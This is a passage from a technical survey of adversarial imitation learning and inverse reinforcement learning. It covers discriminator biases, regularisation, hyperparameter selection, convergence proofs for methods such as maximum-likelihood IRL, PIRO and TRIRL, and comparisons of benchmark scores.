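Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate this with a task of three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner might instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. Half of this learner's steps are from 1 to 2, the same share as for the expert, so the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for that step and the reward is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, which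 gives D = 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. The step back never occurs in the demonstrations and earns 0. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

expert's route: 0.69 + 0.99 · 1.10 = 1.78

detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 · 0.69 + 0.97 · 1.10 = 2.44

The detour earns more, even though the discriminator is optimal.

The correction is to let the discriminator judge the end of the episode as well. After its last step, the learner enters an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves and which has a learned reward r. The researchers mark this state with one extra input to the networks and add it to the expert's episodes too. Staying there forever is worth r/(1 − γ), or 100·r. The expert's route arrives after two steps and the detour after four. If r is 0.69, the value at D = 0.5, and the other rewards stay the same, the returns become

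expert's route: 1.78 + 0.99² · 69.3 = 69.7

detour: 2.44 + 0.99⁴ · 69.3 = 69.0

and the direct route wins. In this example any r above about 0.34 is enough. The correction therefore works through what the discriminator learns about endings, and a badly trained discriminator could still get them wrong.

Kostrikov and colleagues isolated the effect of this bias by replacing the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, so that every step earned 0.69 regardless of the demonstrations. On Hopper, the policy still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behaviour cloning. On simulated arm tasks that reward speed, the bias hurts performance. GAIL's uncorrected reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly.

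Orsini and colleagues also tested the absorbing state as a correction. On their five tasks with variable-length episodes, it removed the large advantage that GAIL's reward otherwise had over the alternatives.

### The discriminator can pick up on the wrong difference

A classifier uses any feature that separates its two classes. If someone recorded the coffee demonstrations in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon, the classifier can tell them apart by image brightness alone. The robot's actions can't change the daylight, so its reward is low whatever it does.

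In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) argue that this gets worse as the learner improves. At first, the learner's behaviour differs from the expert's in obvious ways. Once the robot has learned to lift the block, only incidental features distinguish the two. Performance can then decline. In their simulated tasks, which used camera images and 100 human demonstrations each, a GAIL agent learned to lift a block but failed when two other blocks lay nearby. The positions of the extra blocks were enough to identify the demonstrations.

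TRAIL trains the discriminator to ignore features irrelevant to the task. It uses the first frames of each episode, before the expert or the learner has done anything, so any feature that distinguishes the expert's frames from the learner's must be irrelevant. If the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL reverses the training objective on them, so the discriminator unlearns whatever it was using. TRAIL also stops a learner's episode once the discriminator's score has been above that episode's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator can keep associating it with the expert.

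TRAIL reached the expert's level on four manipulation tasks. GAIL with early stopping but without the first-frame rule did worse on all four and failed completely at inserting a block. When the researchers changed the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations, GAIL with early stopping got worse but TRAIL did not.

According to Żołna and colleagues, general regularisation does not reliably stop a network from using incidental features, because a strongly restricted network will rely on an incidental feature if it is simpler than the relevant one. TRAIL avoids this by adding the knowledge that the opening frames contain no task behaviour. That would not hold for a walking robot already in mid-stride when the recording begins. Pooling demonstrations from several sources, which *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes as common, introduces further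 incidental features, such as the camera or the operator.

### Old samples in the replay buffer

GAIL discards its samples after each policy update, so it needs millions of environment steps. Discriminator-Actor-Critic keeps its samples in a *replay buffer* and trains both the policy and the discriminator on random draws from it. This cut the number of environment steps by a factor of ten on average.

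The discriminator now compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies in the buffer. Suppose the expert and the current policy both have an occupancy measure of 0.03 for some state-action pair, but the average over the buffer is 0.01. GAIL's reward then stays at 1.39 instead of falling to 0.69, so the policy still has an incentive to visit the pair more often.

In principle, an importance weight, here 0.03/0.01 = 3, restores the correct comparison. But computing it requires the occupancy measures of the current policy and the buffer, which are hard to estimate in continuous spaces, and Kostrikov and colleagues expected the weighted updates to have high variance. They left the weights out and found that the algorithm still worked well.

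Blondé and colleagues worried that random batches from the buffer could differ sharply from one update to the next. The large study by Orsini and colleagues suggests that this matters less than expected. The discriminator worked best when its learner samples came from as large a buffer as possible, and in most environments it was better never to delete anything. Old samples may help because the discriminator keeps training on the policy's earlier mistakes, so the policy still gets a low reward if it repeats them. A large buffer also changes slowly, which makes the reward more stable.

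### Does the discriminator need a gradient penalty?

The commonest general remedy is to stop the discriminator's output from changing too steeply. A *gradient penalty* adds this term to its loss:

λ · average of (‖gradient of D with respect to its input‖ − k)²

where k is the desired steepness, often 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With a steepness of about 1, D can change by only about 0.1 between two inputs that are 0.1 apart. It can't be 1 at a demonstrated state and 0 right beside it, so a near miss still earns some reward. A function with such a limit on its steepness is *Lipschitz-continuous*.

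Blondé and colleagues called a limit on the steepness of the learned reward a necessary condition for good performance when the learner uses a replay buffer. In their experiments, a discriminator without any such limit gave the worst results, and the gradient penalty beat the other regularisers they tried. They also proved that if the reward, the policy and the dynamics all have limited steepness, the critic's steepness can be bounded too. Without a limit on the reward, variations can compound from step to step.

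Orsini and colleagues tested this claim in a study of over 500,000 agents. They put more than 50 design choices into a single program, chose most settings at random, and used ten tasks with 11 demonstrations each. Varying the settings together matters because options interact, and a test that changes one choice while fixing the others can favour whichever option suits the fixed settings. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly what to expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

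They compared seven regularisers. *Spectral normalisation*, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, performed best overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, about as well as two standard methods from supervised learning: *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights. Well-tuned agents achieved excellent results without any explicit regulariser on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, which include all but the simplest of the tasks on which Blondé and colleagues had based their claim. Regularisation mattered more on Humanoid and on tasks with a five-fingered robot hand.

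The learning rate explains part of the disagreement. Without a regulariser, the discriminator worked best at a learning rate of one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. A discriminator that learns this slowly is unlikely to become perfect or change the reward abruptly, so the low rate probably acts as a regulariser itself. The exact rate mattered much less with a gradient penalty.

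In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues replied that dropout and weight decay also limit steepness, though less directly. This is a fair point about those two methods, but it doesn't explain the good results with no regulariser. They had also limited their claim to their own, affordable computing setup. Together, the two studies suggest that a gradient penalty isn't necessary on the easier tasks but saves a lot of tuning.

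### Human demonstrations change the ranking

In the study by Orsini and colleagues, a different reward and different training settings worked best with the human demonstrations of door-opening and hammering. Regularisation helped more with human data, and the discriminator worked better with fewer hidden units and a lower learning rate. PUGAIL replaced spectral normalisation as the best regulariser. It treats the learner's data as unlabelled because some of it may already be as good as the expert's.

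Showing the discriminator actions as well as states helped with most synthetic demonstrations, but with human ones it was better to leave the actions out. Orsini and colleagues suspect that timing is the reason. People could stop whenever they considered the task finished, but the learner had to act for exactly 200 steps, so it could go through the same states only at a different speed. People also pause to think, which makes doing nothing the most likely action in some states.

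Two tasks are enough to show that a ranking based on synthetic experts may not hold for the human demonstrations that motivate the approach.

### Supervision and bounded rewards

Recent work has added other stabilisers. Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, combine AIRL's policy loss with behaviour cloning:

policy loss = (1 − α) · AIRL loss + α · error in predicting the expert's actions

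The second term gives the policy a fixed target that does not depend on the discriminator. But it can make the policy resemble the expert so quickly that the policy then learns little from the discriminator. The researchers therefore add random noise to the policy's actions, varying its strength across the samples in a batch, so that the discriminator is trained on both near-expert and clearly wrong behaviour.

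They tested the method on two-player limit hold'em poker, where a player learns the result only at the end of a hand. They learned the rewards from over a million state-action pairs from recorded games, then froze each reward and trained a new agent on it. These agents played a million tournaments against a standard agent that had learned from the game's actual payoffs. The agent with AIRL's reward lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, and the agent with the hybrid's reward won 96 thousandths. Professionals consider a margin of 50 thousandths meaningful.

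The difference is large, but its cause is uncertain because no test separates the effect of the supervised term from that of the noise. The method can also fit the discriminator to true rewards where available, but the paper does not report how much weight this term had in the experiments. AIRL was the only other inverse method in the comparison. The recordings also contained no folds, because players who fold never reveal their cards, so neither method could learn when an expert folds.

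Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, limit the size of the reward. Their method has no discriminator. It trains a soft Q-function and calculates the implied reward as the Q-value minus the discounted soft value of the next state. Earlier methods of this kind pulled these rewards towards fixed targets, such as +1 for the expert's data and −1 for the learner's. RIZE lets both targets follow the average implied rewards as training proceeds, and penalises squared deviations from them with strength c. For a given policy, the best reward then always lies between

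(smaller target) − 1/(2c) and (larger target) + 1/(2c)

With targets of 5 and 10 and c = 0.5, all rewards are between 4 and 11, so the critic never has to fit an extreme value. Karimi and Ebadzadeh tested RIZE on six simulated tasks with three and ten demonstrations. Only RIZE solved Humanoid; behaviour cloning and four other non-adversarial methods failed.

Bounded rewards may not be the whole reason. RIZE also uses a critic that predicts the full distribution of returns instead of just the mean, and both changes helped in ablations. With the recommended targets between 5 and 10 and c between 0.1 and 0.5, the reward can never be negative, which could act as a bonus for staying upright on Humanoid. There is no proof that the method converges.

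### Choosing settings when nobody knows the true reward

All these remedies have their own settings, which researchers usually choose by checking which agents earn the most true reward. In a typical example, *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) scored each candidate configuration by the highest average environment reward from ten evaluations during training. Hussenot and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, object that this is unrealistic, because anyone who had the true reward could train on it directly and would not need to imitate.

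The discriminator's output is a poor measure of how closely the learner matches the expert. An output of 0.5 everywhere can mean that the two match, or that the discriminator is too weak to tell them apart. Choosing settings that bring the output close to 0.5 would therefore favour weak discriminators.

Hussenot and colleagues tested several stand-ins for the true reward on more than 10,000 agents in nine environments. They found that imitation methods are sensitive to their settings, but that a stand-in often leads to a good enough choice of settings. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) chooses among saved versions of one policy by dividing the agent's learned reward by the expert's. If the agent averages 0.6 and the expert 0.8, the ratio is 0.75, and it remains 0.75 if a later discriminator doubles both numbers. However, the ratio cancels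 only errors that change both rewards in proportion, so a discriminator that had learned to recognise the morning light would still give a misleading result. *RACE* (2026) presents a method for choosing among saved robot policies without running them.

Another option is to tune on similar tasks whose reward is known and reuse the settings. Orsini and colleagues got competitive results on all ten tasks with one shared configuration, except that they still used the true reward to choose the discriminator's learning rate and input scaling for each task.

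## Can joint training be proved to converge?

Tuning can make joint training work on one task, but that does not guarantee it will work on the next. A proof would show under what conditions the reward and the policy converge, and how many updates that takes.

Joint training may fail to converge even on a tiny problem. Suppose the coffee robot chooses between a left and a right gap, and the expert goes left 70% of the time. Let w be the reward for going left minus the reward for going right, and p the learner's probability of going left. In each round, the reward update adds 0.1·(0.7 − p) to w, and the policy update then adds 0.1·w to p. Training starts at w = 0 and p = 0.8. Since the learner goes left too often, w becomes negative and p falls. But w is still negative when p reaches 0.7, so p keeps falling. The values of w and p circle the solution (w = 0, p = 0.7) forever, completing a lap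 about every 63 rounds.

A penalty on large rewards stops the circling. If each reward update also subtracts 0.1·w, the distance from the solution shrinks by about 5% per round. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier convergence proofs for adversarial imitation that take a similar approach, swapping the order of the two optimisations and penalising the reward's parameters. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the proofs for GAIL show only that the learned policy becomes indistinguishable from the expert's on average, and give no guarantee about the reward. The example has the same limitation, because it ends with p = 0.7 and w = 0, so the policy is right but the reward is now the same for both gaps.

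### Maximum likelihood as a two-level problem

Zeng and colleagues avoid the circling by making the policy depend on the reward. They pose the task as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

upper level: choose θ to maximise the expert's average of Σ γᵗ · log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)

lower level: π_θ is the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy under the reward r_θ

Here θ denotes the reward network's parameters and t the time step. The upper level maximizes the likelihood of the expert's actions. Transition probabilities again drop out, and the entropy is causal, so the dynamics can be random. The entropy term also gives each reward exactly one optimal policy, so the likelihood depends only on θ.

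In the example with two gaps, the best policy for w goes left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)). At w = 1 this is 0.731, slightly more than the expert's 0.7, so the update lowers w a little. Further updates bring w to log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, where the policy matches the expert and the reward still encodes the expert's preference for going left.

The gradient of the likelihood is the usual expert average minus model average, and computing it exactly would bring back the nested loop. Zeng and colleagues do only one policy step per reward step:

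1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Form a new policy that takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q).
3. Draw one trajectory from the demonstrations and one from the new policy.
4. Add up the discounted reward gradients along each trajectory, and subtract the learner's total from the expert's.
5. Move θ a small step in this direction, and return to step 1.

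### A fast policy and a slow reward

The policy in step 3 has not finished training, which biases the gradient. Suppose the optimal policy for the current reward would go left 73% of the time, but the actual policy has only reached 60%. The expert still goes left 70% of the time. The correct gradient for the left gap's reward is 0.70 − 0.73 = −0.03, so that reward should fall slightly. The estimated gradient is 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10, so the reward rises instead. Drawing more trajectories does not remove the bias, because they all come from the partly trained policy.

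The remedy is to change the reward so slowly that the policy can keep up. Let the error in a round be the largest difference between the soft Q-function of the current policy and that of the optimal policy. Zeng and colleagues prove that

new error ≤ γ · (old error) + (a constant) · (size of the last reward step)

Each policy step multiplies the existing error by γ, and the reward step then adds new error by moving the target. If γ = 0.9 and each reward step adds 0.1, the error can settle as high as 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. If the reward steps are a tenth as large, it settles at no more than about 0.1. The error in the logarithm of any action probability is at most twice the settled error, so with the smaller steps no probability is off by more than about 22%.

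Very small steps have a drawback, because the reward hardly changes. Zeng and colleagues set the step size to α₀/K^σ, where K is the total number of rounds, α₀ is a constant and σ is between 0 and 1. The average squared gradient over the K rounds is then at most of order

K^(−σ) + K^(−(1−σ)) + K^(−1)

The first term comes mainly from the policy lagging behind the reward, and the second from the reward changing slowly. They balance at σ = 1/2, where both the squared gradient and the error in the policy shrink like K^(−1/2), so quadrupling the number of rounds halves their bounds. Halving the bound on the gradient itself takes 16 times as many rounds. These bounds apply to the average over all rounds, so they do not guarantee that the last reward is the best one.

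The proof has three main requirements. Each round must begin by computing the soft Q-function exactly. Under any policy, the robot's state distribution must approach a long-run distribution at a geometric rate, wherever the robot starts. A permanently broken cup would violate this condition unless the episode restarts. Finally, the gradient of the reward network with respect to its parameters must be bounded and must not change abruptly. A network with relu units fails this requirement because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless used such a network in their experiments, with two hidden layers of 64 units. They also approximated the soft Q-function with ten episodes of soft actor-critic training per reward update, instead of computing it exactly.

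A zero gradient means that training has reached a *stationary point*. If the reward is linear, the likelihood is concave, so this point is a global optimum. With a neural network, it can also be a local optimum or a saddle point. For example, the two-layer network u·v from earlier would satisfy the theorem even if training never left u = v = 0.

### Global optimality for very wide networks

Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger result for one kind of network. Its reward is

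r(x) = (1/m) · Σ bⱼ · relu(θⱼ·x), summed over m hidden units

where x is a vector of length 1 that describes the state and action. The signs bⱼ are +1 or −1 at random and never change, so training adjusts only the weights θⱼ, which also start at random values. The soft Q-function has a network of the same form. States may be continuous, but the number of actions is finite.

This proof does not need an exact soft Q-function. After each reward update, the algorithm makes a single *temporal difference* update, which moves the network's estimate of Q a little towards a critic's usual target. For stability, the algorithm keeps the weights within a fixed distance B of their starting values.

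The trade-off is a much weaker bound. After K rounds, the bound on the squared gradient has a term that shrinks like K^(−1/8), plus terms that depend on the width m of the network. Bringing the first term below ε takes on the order of ε^(−8) rounds, compared with ε^(−2) for Zeng and colleagues, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds instead of four. Ignoring constants, getting it below 0.1 takes 100 million rounds.

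Zhang and colleagues also analyse a nested version, which makes two Q-updates in the first round, three in the second, and so on. It needs only about ε^(−4) rounds, but these require on the order of ε^(−8) Q-updates in total, so the single-loop version is simpler but no faster by that count.

Global optimality comes from the width. If a network has a great many units, each weight vector needs to move only slightly to change the total, so few units switch on or off during training. If none switched, the reward would be

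r(x) = (1/m) · Σ bⱼ · (1 if unit j was on for x at the start, otherwise 0) · (θⱼ·x)

which is linear in the weights. The random starting values determine the features, and training only sets the coefficients. The wide network therefore behaves almost like a linear reward with a huge number of random features, and the likelihood is almost concave. Zhang and colleagues show that the departure from concavity is of order m^(−1/2), and conclude that every stationary point is a global optimum as the width goes to infinity.

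This is still more general than a linear reward with a few hand-made features, because enough random ReLU features can approximate a complicated function, including the rule in Binaryworld. The proof also explains why extra width may make training easier. But it covers a network only to the extent that its features stay as they were at the start, and a main reason to use a network is that it can learn useful features.

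The networks used in practice are also far from the infinite-width limit. Another error term in the bound shrinks as m^(−1/4), where m is the network's width, so halving it takes a network 16 times as wide. This factor is 0.35 at a width of 64 and reaches 0.01 only at a width of 100 million. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units and soft actor-critic, instead of the very wide single layer and soft Q-learning assumed in their proof. They list the required width as a limitation.

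Their result on the number of demonstrations needs even more caution. For the learned reward to come within ε of the best possible likelihood with probability 1 − δ, they require at least

2·log(2/δ) / (ε²·m²·(1 − γ)²)

demonstrations. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this gives about 1,800 demonstrations at a width of 64, eight at a width of 1,000, and fewer than one at a width of 10,000. A wider network cannot make data unnecessary. The formula seems to assume that the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/m, which does not follow from the definition of the network.

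Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the method recovers the true reward. But a reward that globally maximizes the likelihood may not be the true one, because shaped versions of a reward produce the same policy and so have the same likelihood.

### Can every update be an improvement?

A bound on the average gradient allows individual updates to make the reward worse. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, aim for a reward update that never lowers the likelihood. They use the fact that, up to a constant, the log-likelihood equals

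(expert's return) − (return of the best policy for this reward)

where returns include entropy. Evaluating a new reward this way requires a new best policy. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the old policy in the second term, which gives an approximation that is easy to compute. At the current reward, it has the same value and the same gradient as the true likelihood. Further away it is too optimistic, because it ignores the learner's ability to adapt.

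For example, suppose the expert now goes right in nine runs out of ten, and the current reward is zero for both gaps, so the policy chooses evenly. If we raise the reward of the right gap by x and lower that of the left gap by x, the expert's average reward rises by 0.9x − 0.1x = 0.8x and the old policy's stays at zero. The approximation therefore rises by 0.8x, however large x is. The true log-likelihood rises from −0.693 to −0.325 at x = 1.10, where the best policy also goes right 90% of the time. It then falls, and by x = 4 it is −0.80, lower than at the start.

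Trust Region Reward Optimization subtracts a penalty to prevent such overshooting. Chen and colleagues prove that

true likelihood ≥ approximation − C · (largest change in any reward)

The right-hand side equals the true likelihood at the current reward, so any update that raises the right-hand side raises the likelihood by at least as much. The proof assumes a policy that is exactly optimal for the current reward, finitely many actions and bounded rewards.

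C is so large that the reward never changes, which is why the likelihood never falls. In the one-step example, with two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula gives C ≈ 16.8. Changing the reward by x then raises the approximation by 0.8x but adds a penalty of 16.8x, so the best update leaves the reward unchanged. The same is true of every task, because a reward change of at most x can raise the approximation by no more than 2x/(1 − γ), and C is always larger than 2/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 with two actions, the gain is at most 200x and the penalty is about a billion times x.

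Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large, which makes the updates too small. They suggest a wider search if the penalised objective has a local maximum at the current reward, but with their constant this is the global maximum, so a wider search would not find anything better. A penalty proportional to the square of the change would allow small steps. Ordinary gradient steps can also guarantee improvement if the policy is exactly optimal. Under the assumptions of Zeng and colleagues, the gradient of the likelihood changes at a limited rate, so any sufficiently short step along the gradient raises the likelihood.

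The guarantee does not extend to the practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), which replaces C with an adjustable weight and exact policy optimisation with a few rounds of soft actor-critic. To adjust the weight, PIRO measures the change in reward on sampled state-action pairs as the square root of the summed squared differences. In the experiments, the target for this change was 0.5. PIRO multiplies the weight by 1.5 if the change exceeds 0.75 and divides it by 1.5 if the change is below 0.33.

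Chen and colleagues list only one reward gradient step per round for the five walking and running tasks. Each round starts with the old and new rewards equal, where the penalty has no well-defined gradient. Taken literally, these settings would give the penalty no effect, and the method would reduce to that of Zeng and colleagues.

### Correcting the reward to fit the policy

In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (TRIRL), Diwan and colleagues look for a reward for which the policy is already optimal when a trust region prevents it from becoming optimal for the new reward. They prove that a smaller reward update in the same direction gives this reward.

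A round starts with a reward r and a policy that is exactly optimal for it, counting entropy. At the beginning, these are a zero reward and a uniformly random policy. The round has five steps, here with a step size of 0.5:

1. Run the policy and train a classifier to tell its behaviour from the expert's. The classifier's output before the final sigmoid estimates d = log(expert's visits / learner's visits) for each state-action pair.
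2. Form a tentative reward, 0.5·r + 0.5·β·d, where β sets the importance of matching the expert relative to entropy.
3. Improve the policy on the tentative reward, but only within a trust region around the old policy. This also yields a multiplier η, which measures how strongly the limit held the policy back. Suppose it is 4.
4. Divide the step size by 1 + η, which gives 0.5/5 = 0.1.
5. Replace the tentative reward with 0.9·r + 0.1·β·d, and keep the policy from step 3.

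Take the expert who goes right nine times out of ten, a learner that starts with even odds, and β = 5.

| Gap | Expert | Old policy | d | Tentative reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.61 | −4.02 | −0.80 |
| Right | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.47 | 0.29 |

The best policy for the tentative reward would go right 99.6% of the time, more often than the expert does. With the trust region, the policy goes right only 75% of the time. For the corrected reward, the difference between the two gaps is 1.10, and exp(1.10) = 3, so the best policy goes right with odds of three to one. That is 75% of the time, the same as the policy with the trust region.

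This also works in tasks with many steps. The trust region subtracts η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy. This has the same effect as adding η·log(old policy's probability of the action) to the reward and dividing the sum by 1 + η. Because the old policy is optimal for r, that logarithm equals r plus shaping terms, which do not change the best policy. With η = 4, the new policy is therefore optimal for one fifth of the tentative reward plus four fifths of the old one:

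0.2·(0.5·r + 0.5·β·d) + 0.8·r = 0.9·r + 0.1·β·d

The new policy is exactly optimal for the corrected reward, so the next round can again start from a matched pair. This also removes the earlier bias, which arose because the policy was not yet optimal for its reward.

Diwan and colleagues also prove that the reward update points uphill on the objective of inverse reinforcement learning, and they conclude that learning improves monotonically. But an uphill direction ensures improvement only if the step is short enough. If the multiplier stays at 4 in the example, the policy goes right 75%, 82% and then 85% of the time, and approaches 86%. A larger β would bring it closer to the expert's 90%. Without the trust region, the step stays at 0.5. The policy then goes right 99.6% of the time after the first round and left 99.6% of the time after the second, and the swings keep growing. The corrected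 step must be below 1/3 here for training to converge. In a real task nobody knows this limit in advance, and Diwan and colleagues say that training could fail to converge with a very loose trust region.

On a small grid, where they could compute everything exactly, both the objective and the divergence from the expert improved steadily, and the method recovered the expert's policy. On robots, the algorithm departs from the theorem in several ways:

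- The classifier only estimates d. If the expert's and the learner's data do not overlap, the true ratio is infinite and the estimate depends on how the classifier happens to extrapolate.
- The policy learner, proximal policy optimisation, takes a limited number of gradient steps and need not find the best policy in the trust region. The reward and the policy are then no longer an exact pair at the start of the next round.
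- The theorem limits the average change in the policy, while the main version of the algorithm limits the change in every state. This produces many multipliers, and the algorithm uses the largest one in the batch.
- The exact reward depends on every classifier since the start of training. The algorithm keeps only the most recent ones and fits a single network to approximate the rest.

A simpler version uses a penalty with a preset multiplier instead of a strict limit. It is closer to the theorem, but it performed worse overall and did poorly on a humanoid robot.

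TRIRL still has a classifier, but an accurate one does not harm it as it does GAIL. On Ant, TRIRL performed well with anywhere from one classifier step per ten policy steps to 20 classifier steps per policy step, while GAIL was highly sensitive to this ratio. TRIRL is probably less sensitive because it uses the log ratio directly, which does not flatten out as the classifier becomes more certain, and because the trust region limits the effect of extreme values.

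### Imitation scores

Zeng and colleagues tested their maximum likelihood method with a single demonstration per task and averaged the scores over six random seeds. All the methods used soft actor-critic. IQ-Learn, one of the baselines, trains only a soft Q-function and computes the reward from it.

| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | Maximum likelihood, state only | Maximum likelihood, state and action | Expert |
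|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 1,154 | 4,363 (quoted) | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 3,016 | 5,227 (quoted) | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The new method has the best score on every task only if one picks the better of its two versions each time. Its lead over f-IRL is mostly small compared with the variation between seeds. On Hopper, for example, it scores 3,122 ± 287, against 3,075 ± 237 for f-IRL. With more demonstrations, f-IRL sometimes scores higher. On Hopper with ten demonstrations, it scores 3,127, against 3,040 for the better maximum likelihood version, and on Humanoid it scores 5,473 against 5,343.

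Zhang and colleagues reported higher scores than the earlier paper on three of the four tasks that both tested, including 5,075 on HalfCheetah and 5,182 on Walker. The scores come from one demonstration and three seeds. The network sizes, the reward learning rate and the ten episodes per reward update are the same as in 2022, so the new theory probably does not explain the gain.

The baselines vary just as much between papers. These are the Hopper scores from three papers, all with one demonstration:

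| Method | Zeng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20 | 21 | 1,034 |
| GAIL | 2,816 | 2,758 | 3,536 |
| IQ-Learn | 2,981 | 3,546 (quoted) | 3,425 |
| f-IRL | 3,075 | 2,994 | 362 |
| Maximum likelihood | 3,122 | 3,263 | 3,316 |
| PIRO | – | – | 3,362 |
| Expert | 3,593 | 3,633 in Chen's test, 3,593 in Zhang's | 3,633 |

IQ-Learn scored 2,981 on Hopper when Zeng and colleagues ran it themselves, but Zhang and colleagues, who found its training unstable, quoted 3,546 from the original IQ-Learn paper. The maximum likelihood method outperforms IQ-Learn if the first figure is used and underperforms it if the second is. The change in f-IRL's score is even larger. Chen and colleagues standardised batch sizes and training steps for all methods, which may have put f-IRL at a disadvantage. A lead of a few hundred points over a baseline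 is therefore weak evidence about the underlying theory.

Chen and colleagues tested PIRO on nine tasks with five runs each. They again used one demonstration per task, except for a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, where they used ten. PIRO had the highest score on every task except Hopper, where GAIL and IQ-Learn both scored higher. On Ant it scored 5,967, against 5,383 for the maximum likelihood method and 5,926 for the expert. The gap was largest in three mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross. In the largest maze, PIRO scored 8.8, the next best method 3.4 and the expert 11.5. On the pen task, PIRO scored 254, far below the expert's 1,063, but no other method scored above 44.

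Diwan and colleagues ran a larger test, with eight tasks and 20 seeds. Six tasks had 30 demonstrations each. In the other two, a humanoid robot imitated human walking and running, with about 35 motion-capture recordings for walking and nine for running. They tuned every method separately for each task. The scores below are averages over the middle half of all runs, scaled so that the expert scores 1.

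| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| TRIRL, strict trust region | 0.79 |
| TRIRL, penalty version | 0.63 |
| GAIL | 0.33 |
| LSIQ, a later variant of IQ-Learn | 0.18 |
| AIRL | 0.17 |
| AMP | 0.12 |
| NEAR | 0.10 |

The TRIRL experiments also tested whether the reward correction was responsible for the method's performance. GAIL with the same trust-region policy learner performed poorly, and so did TRIRL without the correction. Removing the correction gives better evidence for the theory than the scores in the other papers, because it takes out the step that the theorem justifies and leaves most of the algorithm in place.

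TRIRL did not score highest in every test. In a separate test, a version whose reward is linear in learned features scored 0.49 on Hopper, compared with 0.68 for AIRL. On HalfCheetah, the main version scored 1.05 and Successor Feature Matching, a non-adversarial method that matches predictions of future features, scored 1.07. That difference is well within the variation between runs. TRIRL also takes longer to train than the adversarial methods. On Ant, it took 71 to 82 seconds per million environment steps, depending on how many past classifiers it kept, while GAIL took 51.

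## Can the cost be learned without alternating with a policy?

Every method so far learns the reward by comparing the expert with a policy that is itself still learning. The maximum entropy model suggests a shortcut, because the expert's action probabilities already reveal how the expert values the actions in each state. A soft-optimal policy takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so

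log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The definition of Q is known as the soft *Bellman equation*, and rearranging it gives the reward:

reward(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (expected V of the next state)

Suppose the coffee robot stays at the counter and, once a minute, either pours a cup or waits. This problem has one state and two actions. The expert pours 80% of the time, and γ = 0.9. The logarithms of the two probabilities are −0.223 and −1.609, so the soft Q-value of pouring is 1.386 higher than that of waiting. The next state is always the same state, so the rewards are

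reward for pouring = (V − 0.223) − 0.9·V = 0.1·V − 0.223

reward for waiting = (V − 1.609) − 0.9·V = 0.1·V − 1.609

The demonstrations determine the difference between the rewards but not V. Someone has to choose V by another rule:

| Rule | V | Reward for pouring | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| V is zero | 0 | −0.223 | −1.609 |
| The expert's mean squared reward is as small as possible | 5.00 | 0.277 | −1.109 |
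| The two rewards average zero | 9.16 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| Waiting is worth zero | 16.09 | 1.386 | 0 |

All four rows give the same policy. In a problem with many states, V can take a different unknown value in each state, which is the shaping ambiguity again. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate the left side of the first equation and which rule they use for V.

### One network for both reward and policy

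Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, trained a single soft Q-network. Any Q-function implies a policy through the first equation and a reward through the second. With the penalty they used most, the method maximises

(expert's average implied reward) − (1 − γ)·(average V of the starting states) − (1/4α)·(expert's average squared implied reward)

where a larger α means a weaker penalty. The middle term equals the average reward plus entropy that the implied policy would earn, so the objective compares the expert with the best policy for the current reward without having to run that policy. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in Q. A neural Q-network can still get stuck, just as a neural cost can.

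Kang shows that the first two terms add up to the expert's average of log π(a|s), which is what behaviour cloning maximises. With unlimited data, the dynamics therefore matter only through the penalty. The penalty also determines which of the equivalent rewards is learned. If it is weak, the result for the coffee robot is the second row of the table. That result reflects a preference for small rewards, not evidence about what the expert wants.

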